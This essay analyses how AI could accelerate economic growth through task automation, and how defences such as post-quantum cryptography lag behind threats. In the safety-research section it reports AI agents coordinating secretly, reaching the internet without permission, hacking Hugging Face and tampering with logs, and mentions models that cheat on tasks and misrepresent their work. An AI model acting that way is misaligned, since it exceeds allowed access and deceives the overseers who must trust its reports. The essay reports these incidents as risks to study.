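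The same thing can happen within a job. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

### From sectors to tasks

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI. In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, all of them essential. Machines do some, people do the rest, and automation moves tasks from people to machines at a given pace. Neither people nor machines get better at any particular task.

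Automation then has two effects. It spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which leaves fewer for each. It also concentrates workers on fewer tasks. If h is the share of tasks that people still do, concentrating them makes the workforce more productive by a factor of

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ)).

With unlimited machines, this would be the ceiling on output. Tadepalli's ceiling on AI research has the same form. If σ is 0.5, halving h quadruples the ceiling. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about x/(1−σ) a year, which is 4 per cent when x is 2 per cent and σ is 0.5.

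So a steady pace of automation produces steady growth, which may be why a long history of automation hasn't made growth accelerate. For growth to speed up, x has to keep rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded that growth could become explosive if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their finding that, with less automation than this, the sectors that are hard to improve hold growth back.

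### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti extend this model by letting people and machines get better at each task at different rates. A firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper. When it switches a task from a person to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have.

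This splits the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead).

The baseline is the productivity growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from everything unrelated to particular tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year, the baseline was −0.1 per cent a year, capital's share was 0.35 and the machines' lead was 3.6 percentage points a year.

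To get the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start with the growth in the effective productivity of labour, 2.3 per cent a year. They estimate that machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, which is slightly more than the whole increase. On this reckoning, people have barely got better at anything they still do without machines. (The data already exclude the effect of better education.)

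They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 per cent to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42 per cent, and further improvements in those machines would hardly have mattered. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Productivity grew about 2.4-fold in those 73 years, but without the additional automation it would have grown by about 12 per cent.

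The loss is smaller in the individual industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57 per cent of productivity growth in car making, 50 per cent in retail and software, and 20 per cent in computers. These losses are smaller partly because they had only thirty years to build up.

Inventors would have responded to such a freeze, perhaps by finding better ways for people to do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge this and treat the result as a way of accounting for past growth.

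### ChatGPT as a historian

Government statistics cover most of the quantities in this calculation, but not the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimated that share with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

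Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in a January draft they called it the key "weak link" in their results. The published instructions are also a little rough. The car-making prompt includes an instruction to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture prompt.

The finding depends heavily on this step. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the lead over people that the method can establish for machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost nothing would be left of the 87 per cent. The result also depends on σ. The freeze removes 57 per cent of growth if σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen.

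Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms first automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. This is plausible and fits Moravec's paradox, but they haven't tested it. The claim that automation drove much of past growth seems safer than any of the percentages. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which summarises a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at "around half".

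### The value of infinite software

The task model also makes it simple to work out how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely good at some set of tasks.

Each group of tasks contributes its output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ, with a weight for its importance, and these contributions add up to total output raised to the same power. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative. The contribution of a group therefore shrinks as its output grows, and disappears when its output is infinite. A group's part of the sum equals s, its share of all costs. Removing it leaves 1−s of the sum, and reversing the exponent shows that total output rises by a factor of

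(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table gives the increase for three groups of tasks.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
| Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 1.19-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Everything but 5% of costs | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Infinite software would therefore make the economy only about 2 per cent richer when σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for half of labour income and so a third of the economy. They report that automating all of it would raise output by 18 per cent when σ is 0.3 (the formula gives 19). When σ is 0.75, output would more than triple.

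Jones has since used a more pessimistic example. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* estimates that output would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive work, this time counted as half of all inputs. That result requires a σ of about 0.2; with σ at 0.5, output would double.

These calculations hold everything else fixed, including the number of people who do the remaining work. But an AI that did all cognitive tasks would free many office workers. Suppose they doubled the workforce on the tasks that people still did, and did those tasks as well as the existing workers. With σ at 0.3, the gain from automating a third of the economy would rise from 19 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. This is an upper estimate of what moving people could add, because retraining would take time and some displaced workers would retire instead.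 New machines and inventions could add more.

### Simulating the next century

Jones and Tonetti include inventions in their model by letting the economy spend part of its output on research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines quickly and people slowly. Machines then take over more tasks in production and research. This raises output and pays for more research, so each round of automation helps bring about the next.

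The simulation starts in 2020 and uses two sets of numbers. In one, machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business as a whole, where their lead over people grows by 3.6 per cent a year. Economic growth then rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the other, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, with a lead that grows by 9.5 per cent a year. Growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. In slides for a May 2026 lecture, Jones showed a newer version, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth climbs to 13 per cent instead of about 10.

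The date shouldn't be taken too literally, because this second simulation already has growth of 4.2 per cent a year in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate. The explosion comes 40 years later, so an economy that began to behave like the computer industry in 2026 would reach it around 2066.

Jones and Tonetti also try different assumptions about the last few tasks:

- If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes.
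- If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth ends up at about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at their work.
- If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on how strongly automation and research reinforce each other.

When machines improve at their historical pace, incomes look almost the same in all three cases for about 75 years. The cases differ only in how well machines will do the last few per cent of tasks, and until automation reaches those, tasks that all three cases treat alike are the main limit on growth. People still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, that share would take about 110 years to fall to 3 per cent, or somewhat less if automation speeds up. At the computer industry's initial rate of about 4 per cent a year, it would take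 only 46 years.

So we may not be able to tell from growth figures over the next few decades whether an explosion is eventually coming. Balsinde's summary describes the delay as somewhat reassuring, because it may give humanity time to deal with inequality and the risks from AI. But Jones warns that weak links may bring the risks sooner while delaying the benefits.

### Will AI follow the old pattern?

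The two obvious weaknesses in Jones and Tonetti's forecast for the historical case are its assumption about the speed of automation and its fixed list of tasks. A blogger who heard Jones speak criticizes both on Bayesian Investor. The data mostly cover a period when each machine did one job, and for several industries they end in 2017. AI systems now learn skills that carry over to new tasks, so the blogger expects machines to take over the remaining tasks much faster than they took over the earlier ones.

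Jones and Tonetti mention tasks that seem likely to stay with people for decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, or rewiring a renovated building. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth needs, and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

Recent evidence supports this prediction for computer work. At Anthropic, AI with only high-level supervision took over about a quarter of the remaining research and development work in five months of 2026, compared with 1.7 per cent a year in the historical data. But this was digital work at one of the companies best placed to automate it. The blog extends the trend to physical work, arguing that robotics is now held back mainly by a lack of data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering. Companies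 have made few general-purpose robots so far, and overcoming all these shortages by 2030 would be very fast.

The assumption that the list of tasks is fixed is harder to judge. Some of today's tasks, such as repairing computers, are new, and an economy with advanced AI will probably add more. Jones and Tonetti treat most innovations as new ways of doing old tasks, as when a tractor replaced an ox and plough. They point out that when every task is essential, adding new ones can lower output. If people have to do the new tasks, adding them slows growth. New tasks support the optimists' case only if machines can do them from the start, or if they make some of the old tasks unnecessary.

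Bayesian Investor also argues that σ "ceases to matter" once people no longer do the slowest tasks. This is partly right, because machines can multiply and improve, so growth can keep accelerating in an economy that depends only on them. But σ also determines how much a shortage of energy limits everything else, and the blog predicts that energy will be one of the weak links after 2030.

The drafts of the paper suggest that a low σ explains less of Jones's slow growth than the blog claims. The blog attributes the slow growth almost entirely to a low σ and not to slow automation. Between the January and March drafts, σ fell from 0.5 to 0.3, and incomes in 2060 fell from 19 to 13 per cent above trend. Other numbers changed too, but the difference in incomes is small compared with the effect of letting machines improve as they do in the computer industry. The formula for infinite automation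 is very sensitive to σ, while the simulations are less so because Jones and Tonetti adjust their other numbers to fit the same history.

The evidence for a low σ comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of these studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and newer work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures should be higher than σ because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. A σ of 0.75 is therefore hard to defend for the past. AI might still change σ, for example by finding ways to do without a scarce material or skill.

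### What the model leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the broader complaint that the model contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey was responding to the January draft, but most of the objections also apply to the March version.

The model assumes that ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion. In practice, inventions that remove a bottleneck are the most valuable, so companies have good reason to concentrate on them. Similarly, in Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation, owners put more machines into tasks with little data when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. But firms have always had these incentives, and the historical figures already include the results. The objection to the model's assumption therefore works only if AI makes it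 easier to solve a problem once someone has decided to pay for a solution.

Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. A better training method and a better tractor both add to the same stock of ideas, so in the model AI research can't advance faster than other fields and then speed them up.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, with their number growing with investment in AI. This would help less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines take over a task as soon as they can do it more cheaply than people. More digital workers would only add to the fast part of the economy unless they can do the tasks that today's machines can't.

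A stronger point is that AI might make ideas easier to find. Jones and Tonetti's model implies a β of 3, which means that ideas quickly get harder to find, and they keep β fixed. If AI helped scientists combine earlier work and β fell to 2, ideas would still get harder to find, but growth in the historical case would eventually explode, which it doesn't when β is 3.

Finally, in the model either a person or a machine does each task, but many people use AI to help them do theirs. A nurse with a good AI adviser may handle more patients even if no machine can replace the nurse. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, a number they chose by "introspection". If working with AI raised that rate to 2 per cent, the slowest part of the economy would grow four times as fast.

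### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues seems to leave this out, because it sets σ at 1. If σ is 0.3 and AI never does more than 5 per cent of the tasks in sectors outside software research, even an infinite number of AI workers can raise research effort in those sectors by only about 8 per cent. Software could still improve quickly, but the improvement would have little effect on anything else.

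The 5 per cent doesn't have to stay fixed, though. In an extension of their model, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Better AI can take on new tasks as well as doing existing ones more cheaply, so the ceiling on output rises even as output grows towards it.

The formula for the ceiling gives a rough estimate of how fast AI has to take over tasks for growth to keep accelerating. As with Tadepalli's capability returns, each doubling of research effort has to more than double the ceiling. The share of tasks that people do therefore has to fall by a factor of more than 2^(1−σ) with each doubling. This means AI has to take over at least 38 per cent of the remaining human tasks each time if σ is 0.3, or at least 29 per cent if σ is 0.5.

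The condition is harder to meet when σ is low, but for any σ above zero, fast enough automation meets it. The acceleration lasts only as long as automation continues at that rate, so a few tasks that machines can never do would eventually stop it.

Past automation has been surprisingly close to this threshold. Jones and Tonetti assume that research spending grows in line with output, at about 3 per cent a year, so it doubles every 23 years. In that time, machines take over about a third of the remaining human tasks. If we allow for people getting slightly better at their own work, that is almost exactly the share the model requires when σ is 0.3.

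Jones and Tonetti express the same condition with a number they call Φ:

Φ ≈ (rate at which people improve + x/(1−σ)) / growth of output.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The calculated value is 0.95 for the historical case and 2.06 for the computer industry. Even with a Φ of 0.95, growth reaches 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long time.

The historical figure for Φ is too close to 1 to settle whether the true value is above or below it. Φ depends partly on capital's long-run share of income, which the paper gives as 0.36. But the paper's own formula and inputs give a share of 0.41, which would make Φ about 1.13. Growth would then still be slow for decades but would eventually explode.

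We can therefore infer little about dates from the condition being met. For output to rise tenfold in six years with σ at 0.3 and a fixed workforce, the share of tasks that people do would have to fall from 19 to about 4 per cent. Each year, machines would have to take over about 24 per cent of the tasks people still do, around 14 times the historical rate. AI may already be taking over software tasks this fast, but it would have to do the same in hospitals, on building sites and in chip factories.

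### Why one model says six years and another says 2060

Both forecasts end with infinite income, and both include research that AI helps to do. They start from very different places:

| | Davidson and colleagues: six years | Jones and Tonetti: around 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | The day AI does all software research | 2020 |
| Research | Separate sectors for software, hardware and general technology | One pool of ideas |
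| Work that machines do | All software research and 5% of other tasks | 81% of all tasks by 2023, counting older machines as well as AI |
| σ | 1 | 0.3 |
| Doublings per doubling of research effort | Software 1, hardware 5, general technology 0.3 | Machines 3.3, people 0.2 |

The different starting points account for some of the gap. Davidson and colleagues don't say when AI will do all software research, but if that happened in 2035, the explosion they describe would come in 2041.

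Jones and Tonetti's later date doesn't come from pessimism about the returns to research. In the computer-industry case, machines of every kind improve 3.3 times as fast as research spending grows, which is below Davidson and colleagues' figure for hardware but well above their figure for software.

Most of the remaining difference comes from σ and how fast machines take over new tasks. A little automation outside software is enough when σ is 1, but when σ is 0.3, AI has to keep taking over new tasks across the economy, and how fast it does so largely determines the date.

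Researchers can measure the share of software, hardware and other research that AI does, although companies publish little about it. Other groups could repeat the ChatGPT exercise with different models and with people who know each industry, then update it every year to see whether the rate has started to rise above 1.7 per cent.

Economists can also improve their estimates of substitution. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives how easily AI replaces labour from the costs of training and running models, and applies the method to computer vision using data from an experiment. Like the older estimates, its estimate describes substitution between workers and machines, so it wouldn't give σ directly, but it could help narrow the range.

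Two of the assumptions will be much harder to check in advance. One is whether machines can do the last few per cent of essential tasks, since the economy may look the same either way until only those tasks are left for people. The other is whether past returns to research will hold when AI provides thousands of times as much research effort as people ever have.

Spending on AI is early but ambiguous evidence about σ. If σ were low and AI were already a cheap input to a fixed set of tasks, we would expect spending on it to fall with its price. A given level of AI performance gets much cheaper every year, yet OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But computers also took a growing share of income during the dot-com boom, while firms were finding new uses for them, and that share began to fall only afterwards.

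## Protection against threats: can defences speed up as much as dangers?

Jones thinks slow tasks may bring AI's harms sooner, even if they limit its benefits, because damage to one link can be enough to break a chain of tasks. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would not make the economy much richer, but someone could misuse it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

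In the task model from the previous section, with software at 2 per cent of costs and σ at 0.5, infinitely good software raises total output by about 2 per cent. If an attack instead cut the output of software to a tenth of its normal level, total output would fall to 1/(0.98 + 0.02 × 10), or about 85 per cent of normal. A cut to a hundredth would reduce total output by about two thirds. The model leaves out backups and repairs, so real losses would depend on how quickly people got the software working again.

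An attacker may therefore need only one skill that has sped up. Defenders often need a whole series of steps to go well.

### Designing a defence and delivering it

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

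Suppose a defence takes six months to design and six months to manufacture. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to 6.6. With the same speedup, a threat that took 12 months to design and needed no manufacturing would be ready in 1.2 months. Even instant design would save the defenders only another 0.6 months, whereas halving the manufacturing time would save three. Once AI is good at design, spare factories may therefore help defenders more than better AI would.

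Official procedures can cause delays as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* as "asymmetric acceleration". During the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Faster science wouldn't shorten that notice period.

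MacAskill and Moorhouse liken a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

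Governments can change their procedures in an emergency and build factories before they need them. But Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so work on many of them has to begin before the threat appears. The order in which AI's abilities arrive also matters, because defences fall further behind if models that are capable in biology are released before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

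Chan and colleagues expect a more even contest in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. A software fix, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy. But they add in a footnote that human organisations could still slow the defenders down.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

An example came soon afterwards, on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had led each of them independently to weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the cryptography. The companies had told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

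OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the algorithms affected by their cryptography research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that outsiders can't tell whether the findings break these algorithms or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them.

Defenders had an unusual advantage because a replacement already existed. Much of today's cryptography depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but that a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built such a machine yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent several years choosing new methods. It released three "post-quantum" standards in August 2024, according to its *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These standards depend on different mathematics and, according to Anthropic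 and OpenAI, don't share the newly found weaknesses.

So the design stage was over before the threat appeared, and all the remaining delay comes from delivery. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) covers the many things that must change, including network protocols, software libraries, hardware and applications. An organisation often can't upgrade one of these until its suppliers have upgraded another. In a mailing-list thread about *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, one contributor cites NIST's view that a new standard can take 20 years to reach full use.

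The planned dates vary a lot:

| Who is switching | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare | 2029 |
| US federal agencies' most important systems, for agreeing on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| The same systems, for digital signatures | End of 2031 |

*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports the companies' 2029 target. The federal dates come from an executive order of June 2026, summarised in *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders* (Stimers, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch several years from now but brought the date forward after their discoveries, so a determined company can apparently move quickly. But both companies are young, have many engineers and are unusually well informed about the danger.

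The government has also tried to hurry others. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. For equipment that can't be upgraded yet, the agency suggests longer keys for existing methods as a stopgap. On the same day, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, supported a faster switch, according to Paoletto (2026) in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed that organisations with sensitive data should speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

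Switching quickly matters even if nobody can break today's encryption, because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they can break it. Suppose an agency switches at the end of 2030, and a message it sends the day before has to stay secret for ten years. A method that breaks the old encryption before the end of 2040 would expose it. Switching in mid-2027 would move that date to mid-2037, but wouldn't protect anything that attackers had already copied and could still use. Signatures don't have this problem, since nobody can forge one until the method is broken, which may be why their deadline is a year later.

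Doubt about the replacement has also grown slightly. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company found no practical way to break them but was now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in the standards, and the NSA still recommends them.

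AI has therefore started to test the new defence before most organisations have installed its first version. If such results keep coming, the ability to replace an algorithm easily, which security specialists call crypto-agility, may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Organisations can also use the old and new methods together, so that an attacker has to break both, although Coker notes that this takes more computing power. Combining them also gives some protection against mistakes made in a hurry. The mailing-list contributor warned that many early implementations of new methods have severe bugs.

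### Has finding flaws sped up more than fixing them?

The December findings suggest that AI has sped up the discovery of weaknesses more than their repair. The two companies found the weaknesses during routine tests of new models, but expect to need up to seven months to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems. Everyone else will probably need years. This is only one case, though, and because the companies withheld their timelines, outsiders cannot calculate how much AI sped up the discovery. A weakness in the mathematics is also unusually hard to fix, because every system that uses the method needs a replacement.

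For an ordinary software bug, one patch may be enough, but patching quickly has its own risks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update meant to help its software recognise new methods of attack. The update was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

AI didn't cause that outage, but it could make such failures more common even if everyone is as careful as before. In an invented example, if one patch in a thousand causes an outage, an organisation that installs 500 patches a year has an outage every two years on average. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the organisation patches them all, it has five outages a year. AI could also lower the failure rate by helping to test patches, but most operators will probably be reluctant to let it change a critical system without some human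 checks.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), which Chan and colleagues cite, argued that extra effort by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one. The table shows how many flaws attackers can use, on average, if defenders fix all the flaws they find and if they fix only half of them.

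| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In this example, better AI eventually leaves attackers with almost no flaws to exploit if defenders fix every flaw they find, but it never helps defenders who fix only half. Whether cybersecurity favours the defence in the long run may therefore depend less on the AI than on how many organisations install the patches. The example also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but AI writes a great deal of new code, which can contain them.

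Defenders can gain time if they get the best tools first. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Defenders probably have a longer head start in this case, since the models that found the weaknesses haven't been released yet. But it would have to last about four years to reach the first federal deadline, and even longer to protect small organisations that can't afford a quick switch.

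### Automated safety research

AI safety research can take effect faster than vaccines or encryption, because a company can apply a new training method to its next model without waiting for factories to produce it or millions of users to adopt it. Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems have already found better solutions to one research problem in this field than human experts had.

Success on that one problem may not carry over to others, though. In AI research generally, agents do best when they have a number to improve, so they will probably help most with safety failures that researchers can already measure, such as how often a model tells users what they want to hear instead of the truth.

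Deciding which safety research is worth doing is harder. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models could, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. But a model can correctly predict that a method will improve a test score even if the test doesn't measure anything important for safety.

Chan and colleagues also note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. If people have to check every result, checking becomes the slow step, and adding more AI researchers won't speed it up.

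Mistakes may also do more damage in safety research than in capabilities research. If a new training method makes a model less capable, its developers will usually notice when they test the model. But a method that teaches a model to hide deception can look just like one that removes the deception.

Researchers also have to know which failures to look for. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A list of failures drawn up in advance could easily have missed this combination. Chan and colleagues also note that recent models have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has worked out how to use AI reliably to oversee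 them. Safety research may therefore be speeding up while the problem it has to solve gets harder.

### Choosing what to speed up

AI can speed up work on both a danger and the protection against it, yet still cause the danger to arrive first. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous technology would take five years to develop and the protection against it four, so the protection would be ready a year early. If AI makes work on the danger three times as fast and work on the protection twice as fast, they take 20 and 24 months, and the protection arrives four months late.

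In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development as a general response. This means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He doubted that people could permanently prevent a technology that many groups wanted to build, but thought they could influence which technologies came first. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many countries had the means to attack with it. Some current proposals to slow AI development apply the first half of this idea.

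Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the second half to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They propose speeding up tools that help people understand the world, such as better forecasting; tools that help people coordinate, for example by negotiating and checking agreements; and tools aimed at particular risks, including automated safety research. General progress in AI largely determines when such tools become possible, but they think developers can bring a tool forward by collecting the right data, building software around existing models or giving the work more computing power. They also think that getting a protective tool even slightly sooner is valuable if it then arrives before the danger.

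In the example above, bringing the protection forward by five months would restore the original order. The tool would also have to reach the people who need it, and the cryptography case suggests this can take much longer than building it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic about delivering defences. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacking AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI can cover much of the planet with factories within a few years, slightly weaker AI should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in people's buildings in the same time. He also expects cybersecurity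 to favour defenders eventually.

This is a good objection to that scenario, because the same factories could supply both sides. In the vaccine-style example, also making manufacturing ten times as fast would cut the total from 6.6 months to 1.2. But the objection holds only if physical production speeds up before the attack or at the same time. If software speeds up first while robots are still scarce, as Forethought expects, there could be a period when AI can design new threats but nobody can build defences quickly. People would also have to install the defences before seeing an attack.

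Some people doubt that protective technologies can be separated from dangerous ones. A model that finds a weakness in encryption is useful to both a bank and a thief, and so is most research that makes AI more capable. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. For tools like these, speeding up the protective use may mean controlling who gets access first and for how long. The objection is weaker for the later steps of protection, which take the longest, because an air filter or an installed patch is of little use to an attacker.

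Another objection is that markets determine what gets built first, since companies build whatever sells. This is largely true of AI companies, which have much stronger commercial reasons to improve their models' abilities than to prepare for a pandemic. Customers pay for security, but mostly to protect themselves, and much of the benefit of stopping an epidemic or a failure of the banking system goes to other people.

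Governments can, however, change which products sell. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes, grants of computing power and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before it exists. The post-quantum standards show that public institutions can get a defence designed years before the threat arrives, and procurement rules may now help get it installed. From 1 January 2027, new US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, and Stimers reports that the June order directs regulators to require many federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

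## Comparing the cases: does the order matter more than the pace?

People need to know what is already speeding up before they choose what to speed up. In the table, a cycle is the time from the start of one round of work until someone can build on its result.

| Process | Length of a cycle | Quality of feedback | Main constraint | Evidence of acceleration by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
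| Mathematics | Hours to days for a proof | Exact, if a computer checks the proof | People's understanding of the results | Very strong: two Millennium problems and half of a third |
| AI research | About three months for a leading model, less for smaller changes | Good for training efficiency, poor for choosing questions | Judgement, and chips for experiments | Moderate: about twice as fast at Anthropic, no significant change at Google DeepMind as of October |
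| Chip technology | Many months | Good in simulation, slow on real chips | Manufacturing | Weak: some fast designs, but AI's share of the credit is unclear |
| Chip factories | Years | Slow | Construction, power and equipment | None that anyone can credit to AI |
| Robots and other factories | Perhaps a year per doubling, if robots did all the work | Slow and expensive | Dexterity, and the small number of robots | Little |
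| Everyday work | Months to years for a firm to reorganise | Varies by job | Reliability and adoption | Strong in tests, barely visible in employment or productivity |
| Defences | Hours for a software patch, up to 20 years for an encryption standard | Good for software, slow for vaccines | Delivery | Strong for finding flaws, weak for fixing them |

Short cycles and clear feedback explain most of the differences between the cases. Mathematics has sped up most in proofs, which have both. It has sped up less in developing new concepts, where, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, it can take a century to find out whether one was a breakthrough. Everyday work fits this pattern less well because much of it is digital and quick, but firms are slow to reorganise around a new tool.

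The lack of acceleration in factories is weaker evidence against an industrial explosion than it looks. The chip factories that open in 2026 follow plans that companies made years ago, when AI could do much less, so even people who expect an explosion wouldn't expect to see one yet.

### Three paths

Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* argues that learning the likely order of such changes would help people decide what to do at least as much as learning the dates. Early changes affect who has power, what people believe about AI and which tools they have when later changes arrive. Forethought describes three possible paths:

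- In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough starts a rapid intelligence explosion. The world suddenly has to deal with superintelligent agents, possibly ones that nobody controls.
- In a turbocharged economy, AI does more and more ambitious tasks in many sectors. Research speeds up but still needs people, some owners become extremely rich and many workers lose their jobs. An intelligence explosion comes later.
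- If epistemics come first, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does much else. It works in the background, more like infrastructure than like an independent agent.

On the silent path, AGI arrives in a world with roughly today's institutions. Forethought would therefore prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown at the critical time, and leave most other problems to people with superintelligent help.

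The turbocharged economy requires different plans. By the time AGI arrives, AI will be a much bigger political issue and different people may be in power. Plans that require strong political will are more realistic in this case, but governments may struggle to keep up with companies, or a private group may try to take over a government. Societies would also have had time to learn to handle AI agents of roughly human ability, so it makes sense to work out laws for such agents early.

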